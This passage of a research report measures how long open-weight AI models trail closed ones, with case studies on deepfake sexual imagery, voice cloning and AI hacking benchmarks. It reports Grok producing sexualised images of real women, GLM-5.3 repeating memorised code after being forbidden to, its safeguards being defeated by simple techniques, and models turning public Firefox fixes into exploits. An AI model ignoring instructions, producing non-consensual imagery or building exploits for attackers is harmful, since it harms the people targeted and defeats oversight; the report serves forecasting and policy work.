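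Hienerth and colleagues suggest that users benefited from "efficiencies of scope". Thousands of people with different skills, each spending a little, may find solutions that a few specialists with better equipment overlook. This is close to the best-of-many argument, but here the attempts also differ in kind. The researchers present this explanation as speculation, and their data can't separate it from others, such as users' better knowledge of the sport.

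The users' advantage did not last. From 1974 to 2000, the only period in which both users and manufacturers produced important innovations, the cost per innovation was about the same for both groups. From 2000 to 2010 users spent about $60 million without producing any, while manufacturers produced four. One reason is that manufacturers switched from fibreglass, which people could work with at home, to moulded plastic, which was much harder to modify. Experts estimated that about half of all kayakers were making at least small improvements when kayaks were made of fibreglass. By 2010 only about 6,000 of 1.2 million kayakers were innovating.

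Closed models resemble the plastic boats, since users can't reshape them, and open-weight models resemble fibreglass. The comparison fails on cost, because a kayaker could build a whole boat in a garage, while no hobbyist can build a leading language model that way. Kayaking therefore supports the explanations based on numbers, variety and users' knowledge, and shows what can happen when users lose access to the material, but it can't show that a crowd would overcome the cost of training.

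### Where professionals keep the lead

Professionals have kept a clear lead where quality depends on the scale of training. GPT-3, the leading video generators and the best current language models all required far more computing than volunteers could obtain. Fine-tuning can't close this gap if the base model lacks the knowledge the task requires.

Professional labs also tend to stay ahead where feedback is slow or expensive, as it was for anyone trying to replicate GPT-3. A small team could not afford many mistakes, and having many contributors doesn't solve this if each attempt costs millions.

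Professionals have the advantage in breadth and reliability for a different reason. A viral clip needs only the best of many attempts, but customers of a general service also see the ordinary results. Reliability matters especially on long tasks. A system that completes each step correctly 95% of the time will finish a 32-step task only about 19% of the time, if the errors are independent. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72% of the time. Someone who can easily retry may not need that reliability, since ten full attempts at 19% give about an 88% chance of at least one success.

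For a new field, the following questions should help in judging whether amateurs are likely to match professionals:

1. Can anyone download a base model that already has most of the necessary ability? If not, can a small group train one for thousands of dollars instead of millions?
2. Does the task mainly draw out what the base model knows, or does it need a large body of new knowledge?
3. How many people are trying, and how different are their approaches?
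4. Can they tell a good result from a bad one quickly, cheaply and correctly?
5. Is one success enough, or must the tool work every time and on every request?
6. Are professionals trying to do the same thing, or are law, reputation or policy holding them back?

The first question matters most. If the answer to both parts is no, favourable answers to the others will rarely be enough.

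## How far do freely available models trail the best closed ones?

Amateurs depend on base models that companies publish, so the useful measurement is how long companies take to publish one as good as the best closed model. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, mainly because researchers use different tests and definitions of catching up.

### Timing the lag

The basic method is to measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test and an open-weight model first matching it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025. The lag at those scores was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

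The 17-benchmark study, which found longer lags on private questions than on public ones, repeats this procedure about 110 times across nine public and eight private benchmarks. On most of them, it draws a line at every 5% of the score range and records the first closed and the first open model to cross each line. Few benchmarks have results for every model, so the first open model on record may not be the true first. The authors discarded a pair of models when they thought a missing model would have changed the gap a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the authors overruled it only to keep pairs it had rejected.

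The measured lag depends heavily on when an open model is judged to have caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same OpenAI model, o1-preview, but finds a lag of 8.5 months. It compares average scores across a whole set of tests, and on that average DeepSeek's original R1 was still 12.1 points behind. The updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025. Both figures are defensible, because the original R1 had matched o1-preview on some tests but not on the set as a whole.

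### Putting many tests on one scale

A test stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right. Simple mathematics word problems separated the models of 2023 but can't separate those of 2026, so anyone comparing models over several years has to join old tests to new ones. Cloutier and colleagues start again with new tests for each of three periods. Epoch AI instead combines 41 benchmarks in one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics, which resemble those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The central formula is

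expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (*α* = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (*α* = 0.21) |
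|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The method estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only the scores. This works because some models have taken both old and new tests. Their results show how much harder the new tests are, so models that took only one or the other can be placed on the same scale. The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method needs at least four usable scores for each model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may rank low despite being very good in its field, so the index would probably miss much of the amateurs' best work.

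In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no measurable gap. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. That is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because four months is well inside the earlier range and Epoch AI had changed its method. The first estimate averaged the time between two curves, while the second measured the gap for each day of the period.

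The four-month figure is also generous to open models. Because every score on the index is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is very probably slightly worse can count as equal. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would be six months.

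A rough check supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So open-weight models were probably about six or seven months behind in early 2026. The gap then narrowed. Mozilla's report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model five points behind the best closed one on 1 September, or roughly four months at the same rate.

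### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's stricter figure, six months, is at the top of the 17-benchmark study's range for public tests (4 to 6 months) and below its range for private ones (8 to 10 months). This is unsurprising, since Epoch AI's index mixes both kinds of test. It is less clear which kind measures the gap more accurately.

Leaked questions are the simplest explanation for the difference, but Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can also raise scores by training on practice tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark. Epoch AI thinks that developers of open-weight models probably do more of this than their closed rivals, so its own index may understate the gap. Keeping the questions private prevents leaks, but developers can still train on the general kind of task. The 17-benchmark study therefore suggests that the gap in everyday work is larger still, though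 it describes this as speculation. Cloutier and colleagues' experience is consistent with that. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but their own staff still preferred Fable for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to the better software around Fable.

Other errors exaggerate the gap on private tests. Testers often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use another company that hosts the same model and promises not to keep the data. Some hosts run a model with small faults that lower its scores. Developers of closed models also had some exposure to the questions in at least two of the private tests, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, which may have raised their models' scores. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent tester who ran every model in the same way.

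Measuring the lag between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score adds a further bias. Scores vary by chance, so the first model to reach the score often had a lucky run. If a benchmark has tested twenty closed models and five open ones, a lucky early result is more likely among the closed models. The lag is then measured from too early a date and looks longer than it was.

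Allowing for errors in both directions, six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag on unfamiliar tasks, with shorter lags on familiar ones. Some narrower tests give similar results. On Epoch AI's September 2026 test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. On hacking tasks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months, and AISI found four to seven.

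### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The studies also disagree about the trend. In the 17-benchmark study, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since on both public and private tests. But yaroslavvb, using Artificial Analysis's composite index, found the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and lags of about 2 to 3.5 months for recent models. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, but only R1 reasoned at length, so a measure that follows each record-setting open model can jump by months within weeks. The index also scores every model on today's hard tests, which makes its figures for older, weaker models unreliable.

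Cloutier and colleagues report that open-weight models are catching up faster. In their most recent period, which they date from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, an open-weight model took 4.8 months to pass the first leading closed model, down from 8.5 months in the period before. They say the time has halved with each period, but this rests on only three periods and on their choice of which model began each one. When they started the latest period with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead, the time was six months.

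A forecast from June 2026 shows the risk of extending such trends. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post from an AI vendor, projected one index forward until the gap reached zero on that date. The post also averaged the lag over 18 tests and got an almost flat line at just under five months. Most of the improvement came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December and found the best open-weight model still 93 days behind.

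METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. Mozilla calculated from METR's data that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and that closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. Open models therefore trailed by log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months. Mozilla also estimated that open models' task length doubled every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but they may not hold.

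The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 probably shortened the lag. The newsletter Interconnects judged that the gap had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed estimate of six to nine. One release can change the figure that much because only a few companies publish models near the frontier.

### Measuring on release day

Raschka's figures show that the lag grows between open releases. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Estimates made on the day an open model is released therefore measure the lag at its lowest. If open models came out every *N* days, each *R* days behind at release, the average lag would be about *R* + *N*/2.

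A release-day figure also measures the lag only at the new model's highest score, while forecasters of dangerous capabilities care about a particular level, which may be lower. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, scored 323 on the index that Raschka used. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November with a score of 337. Unless another open-weight model got there first, only closed models had reached 323 for 148 days, and only closed models had reached 337 for 64 days. Kimi's release ended both leads, but the headline figure includes only the shorter one. A dangerous capability could appear at any level between two open models' scores, so a forecaster should average the lag over all levels, which gives a longer lag than counting from release days.

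### Looking backward and looking forward

Suppose a closed model first reaches some level on date *A* and an open-weight model reaches it on date *B*. The lag is *B* − *A*, but a researcher can assign it to either date. Assigned to *B*, it is a *backward-looking* lag, which measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have just reached. Assigned to *A*, it is a *forward-looking* lag, which measures how long open models will take to reach the level that closed models have just reached. A forecaster needs the forward-looking lag, which is the *L* in *T* + *L*, but all the estimates for 2026 above are backward-looking.

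Nobody can yet measure the forward-looking lag, the time until an open model matches a closed one, for recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 on 3 December, and no open model had reached that score, so the lag had not ended. Ignoring unfinished cases would bias the estimate toward short lags, because among levels that closed models first reached three months ago, the only completed lags are shorter than three months. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they record those patients as having survived at least that long.

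If the lag is stable, the two figures are equal. If it is changing steadily, the forward-looking lag *F* follows from the current backward-looking lag *G*. Let *r* be the number of months by which the backward-looking lag grows each month. By the time open models reach today's frontier, *F* months from now, the backward-looking lag will be *G* + *rF*, and that is the very lag in question, so

*F* = *G* + *rF*, and therefore *F* = *G* / (1 − *r*)

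If the backward-looking lag is eight months and grows by two months a year, *r* is 1/6 and the forward-looking lag is 9.6 months. If the backward-looking lag instead shrinks by two months a year, the forward-looking lag is about 6.9 months.

This correction is modest when the lag changes steadily, but the lag can also jump. It rose from about six months for GPT-2 to between 23 and 33 months for GPT-3. Past lags can't predict such a jump when the cost of reaching the next level rises sharply.

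### Models that run at home

The leading open-weight models are far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Interconnects. Even with each parameter compressed to about half a byte, the weights alone would fill 48 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards, which would cost up to $120,000. An amateur can rent hardware or pay a company that hosts the model, but either supplier could notice misuse and cut them off. The lag of models that fit on a user's own machine is therefore more relevant to use that nobody can monitor.

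In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open ones that fit on a single gaming card. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. After setting some aside for running the program and for about 8,000 tokens of text, Epoch AI calculated that it could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. It then drew a trend line through the scores of each group and measured the average distance between the lines:

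| Measure | Average lag of home-sized models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's composite index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| Arena, blind votes by users | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarised this as a lag of 6 to 12 months. The longest lag comes from users' own requests rather than fixed questions, as one would expect if developers tune small models to known tests, which Epoch AI suspects they do. The size limit is also optimistic for difficult work, because models that reason at length may write 20,000 tokens, which Epoch AI estimates would take about 15 gigabytes of memory instead of under 7. By the same arithmetic, that leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

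Models small enough to run at home have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in the 24 months to May 2026. It calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural zero, so a score of 20 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 10. In September, Mozilla put the best model that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below the leading model, and the best that runs on a single server 10 points below.

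Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, has since scored 52 on the same index, a point above the much larger GLM-5.2. No closed model had scored above 50 before March 2026, and Qwen3.8-27B was available by November, so the lag was at most about eight months, which agrees with the 2025 finding.

Open models do much worse on an unfamiliar test. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tests how well AI agents can program open language models through their weights. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0. The best open model tested, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 7.5, about level with the smallest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is one unusual task, and the researchers ran the open models on their own chips, so they probably left out the largest ones. Still, the result suggests that a model small enough to run at home can match last spring's best models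 on familiar tests and be of little use on a new kind of technical problem. That matters if the dangerous task is also unfamiliar.

### Private models and amateur builders

Laboratories have their models before the public does, as they did with GPT-3 and Gopher, so every lag described here is measured from too late a date. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic's Mythos, the basis for Fable 5, was finished up to 114 days before Fable's release. Counting from the end of training would lengthen a four-month lag to nearly eight months for Fable 5 and about eleven for a model held back as long as GPT-4. Some models are never released. The extra time helps defenders only if the laboratory warns them about what its unreleased model can do.

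The figures are also very weak evidence of what amateurs can build, since companies made the record-setting open-weight models. No comparable series exists for volunteers who train their own language models, because they have not come close to the frontier since GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so people often confuse the lag between open and closed models with the one between countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed together, had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. If a company stopped publishing its weights, the lag for everyone who depends on them would start to grow by a day each day.

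## How fast have harmful digital abilities reached anyone who wants them?

The general lag of several months is a poor guide to how fast any particular harmful ability spreads. The ability to make fake sexual images of real people reached the public with almost no lag, because hobbyists built the tools. Hacking ability has taken roughly four to seven months to reach the public, and it spread because companies published capable models. Voice cloning is closer to the case of fake sexual images.

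### Sexual images of real people

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who posted face-swapped pornography in late 2017. Within about two months, other hobbyists had a free program for making it. No laboratory or studio had offered such a tool before, so the hobbyists had no closed product to catch up with. Professionals later made the process much easier by publishing base models that could draw almost anything, which people then adapted with LoRA.

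Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured how common the tools had become by the end of 2024. They collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader, nearly all of which are meant to produce realistic pictures of one person. They found 34,439 models, four-fifths of them LoRA add-ons. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

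The researchers then took 15,349 of the more popular versions of two open-weight image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. Judging from names and descriptions, they counted 2,083 versions that were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women.

These figures measure the supply of tools, not of sexual images. For ethical reasons the researchers did not run any of the models, so they relied on labels. Only 14.5% of the Celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", and well under 1% carried "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 14 depicted pornographic performers. The count also leaves out models shared privately. Not all the targets were famous, and at least one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

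New base models quickly led to new fakes. The first Celebrity model appeared on Civitai within about three months of Stable Diffusion's release. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of Celebrity models jumped that month. By December people were uploading almost 2,400 a month, and 44% of that month's Flux add-ons in the sample depicted identifiable people.

Only 2,804 users had uploaded a Celebrity model, one of whom had uploaded 975. Together, these users had earned about $1,500 in tips, so money was probably not their main motive. The figures of 20 pictures and 15 minutes for making an add-on come from model descriptions and online tutorials, including a video that advertised how fast the process was. Some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures. A beginner's first attempt would presumably take longer than 15 minutes, but still hours rather than months.

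### What filters on closed services prevented

A company that runs a closed image generator can refuse requests and check each picture before the user sees it. Hawkins and colleagues write that such filters often make fake images of real people harder to produce, but do little once people run a model on their own computers.

Filters on closed services did not stop everyone. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one drew more than 45 million views. 404 Media traced the images to a group using Microsoft's closed image generator. Microsoft then tightened its filters for every user at once, which nobody can do for a model that people have already downloaded.

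A closed service also has strong filters only if the company running it wants them. Around New Year 2026, many users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, asked it to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X restricted the feature after governments in several countries objected. This figure is hard to compare with the 15 million add-on downloads over two years, since one add-on can make any number of pictures. But a closed service with weak filters probably gives the ability to more people than add-ons do, because using it takes no skill and no graphics card.

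Websites that host models can also restrict them, but with less lasting effect. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

### Cloned voices

An individual was also early to release a voice-cloning tool. James Betker, an engineer, trained a speech model called Tortoise on gaming graphics cards at home and published it in spring 2022. It could imitate a voice from a few short clips. ElevenLabs opened its proprietary service to the public in January 2023, and within days people were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying offensive things.

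The amount of fraud is hard to establish. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024, but that total covers everyone who pretended to be a relative, an official or a company and does not separate out cloned voices. Some individual cases are large. Hong Kong police said that an employee of a multinational firm, later identified as the engineering company Arup, paid HK$200 million (about $25 million) after a video call with fabricated colleagues.

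Closed services have done little to stop people making deepfakes, but they can help investigators afterwards. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. A magician had made the audio with ElevenLabs for about a dollar. ElevenLabs suspended the account, which would not have been possible if he had run an open-weight model himself. Regulators fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

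### Hacking ability up to July 2026

Researchers have measured hacking more carefully than any other harmful digital ability. Most of their tests concern *vulnerabilities*, which are software flaws that let an outsider do something the owner did not intend, and *exploits*, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at building exploits.

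Lyptus Research, a safety organisation, made one of the first estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Clark (2026) summarised its study in April in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. Much as METR does, Lyptus measured the length of the offensive cyber tasks models can handle by how long a person would need to do them. That length had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* adds that the study used 291 tasks, that the best closed models could handle about three hours of work, and that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. Because that lag equals the recent doubling time, open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

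AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July. Of its 70 short tasks, 18 needed little more than a technical background and 8 needed the skill of someone with at least ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

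The longer test simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't follow a long plan through. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. The network contains deliberate weaknesses and nobody defends it, so even a complete run would not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

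DeepSeek V4-Pro was even cheaper than GLM-5.2. On tasks that both it and Claude Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, against $12.50 for Opus. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if some succeed, which won't happen if the model stalls at the same step every time.

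The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different tests and arrived at the same four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. It was still far behind the newest closed models on both of CAISI's main hacking tests:

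| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an exploit it can build for each. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 security puzzles. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the table compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public, and on a private test of software engineering CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. The four-month figure may therefore make GLM-5.2 look somewhat better than it is, as public tests tend to do.

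### Did open models repeat the jump of April 2026?

The best closed models abruptly got better at hacking in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI scores of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5 on expert-level tasks. Both models completed AISI's 32-step network attack, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts.

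Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro whether open models would repeat the jump.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview, while the most reliable closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 was more clearly behind on ExploitBench,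 where it never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

GLM-5.3 came closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained it on practice hacking tasks. Z.ai published the weights in late August, after a two-week delay for safety work. By its own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

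*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concluded that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a hosting company's blog, gives the scores as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never those of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic sells a closed rival, so it has a commercial interest in these conclusions. But twelve days earlier, CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

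Broader measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that it trailed closed models by six to seven months on a version of the same hacking index. Counting back from August, that puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result, since the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also mostly concern exploits. The index is probably the better guide to overall ability because it draws on many tests. Anthropic's result suggests that an open model took about five months to catch up on at least one demanding task.

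Tests by Irregular, a security company, also suggest a longer lag. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

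In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. An AI-assisted review concluded that code the model memorized in training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so this doesn't necessarily distort the gap between open and closed models. But a high score for finding flaws in well-known software may overstate how well a model would do on a program it has never seen.

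The measurements of the hacking lag so far are:

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Test | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Several | Internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking benchmarks | 4 |
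| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

The lag narrowed between 2025 and June 2026 by AISI's measurements, which used the same methods throughout. The October figure may mean that the April jump widened the lag again, or only that Epoch AI's benchmarks put open models at a greater disadvantage than AISI's tasks do.

These are all backward-looking lags. For the April jump, the forward-looking lag was about five months if Anthropic's comparison is right. If Epoch AI's index is right, open models had not reached Mythos Preview's level by the end of August, so the lag was longer. Early benchmark results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3. If it was the first open model to reach Mythos Preview's level, the lag was about seven months.

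Meanwhile, closed models have advanced. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model also built 948 working exploits for flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level on its own risk scale.

### From a published fix to a working attack

Benchmarks use old flaws or artificial networks, but researchers at Epoch AI tried something closer to a real attack. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it. During this interval, called the *patch gap*, an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and use it against people who haven't yet received the update.

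Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 attack six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out. For every version, the model produced a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. No provider's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

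The team wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but $1,000 understates what the attack required. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary trials and building a realistic test environment. A real beginner might not have managed that part, though somebody could do it once and share the result. A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost about as much and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

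Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3's six out of six is not necessarily a better result, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while GLM-5.3 could presumably choose the most promising fix for each version. Still, both models can turn fixes into working exploits. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, so an exploit built in two days could still be useful for several more days.

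### Do individuals' own harnesses close part of the gap?

A good harness can raise a model's score considerably, and an individual can write one. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, tested open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. When used alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.1, but together they could find and exploit more vulnerabilities than either could alone, because they approached the problems differently. Models from different companies probably share fewer blind spots than fine-tuned versions of one base model.

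*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that governments pay too much attention to the model and too little to the software around it, known as the harness. The paper cites AgentFlow, a project by Liu and colleagues in which an automated search for better harnesses contributed a great deal to an open-weight model's results. In the paper's own experiment, the harness found all nine target flaws with assistance but none when it ran autonomously, and the assisted result took months of design work and specialist knowledge. For now, a harness seems to let an expert get much more out of an open model while doing little for a beginner. Automated search could change that if people start sharing the harnesses it finds.

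Harnesses help closed models as well. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that, in a test by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security puzzles, as many as some closed set-ups. Claude Opus, in Graphistry's own harness, solved 35. A better harness therefore narrows the gap between open and closed models only until users of closed models adopt it too, except on tasks that the closed services refuse.

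Larger token budgets have a similar effect. Lyptus found that raising the budget of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Open models are cheap enough that their users can afford such budgets, but it is unclear whether those models would improve as much with more tokens, because GLM-5.2 stalled early on AISI's network.

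### Test scores and attacks in the world

Most of these tests measure what a model can do alone against a target with no active defense. The harm also depends on who is using the model and on *uplift*, which is how much better a person does a harmful or difficult task with a tool than with what they already had. None of the lag figures above measures uplift. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the lag between release dates, the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute, and the arrival of actual attacks. Researchers have measured only the first carefully.

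Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is reasonable evidence that the release did not cause an immediate wave of disasters, but a month is a short time, and attackers rarely reveal their tools.

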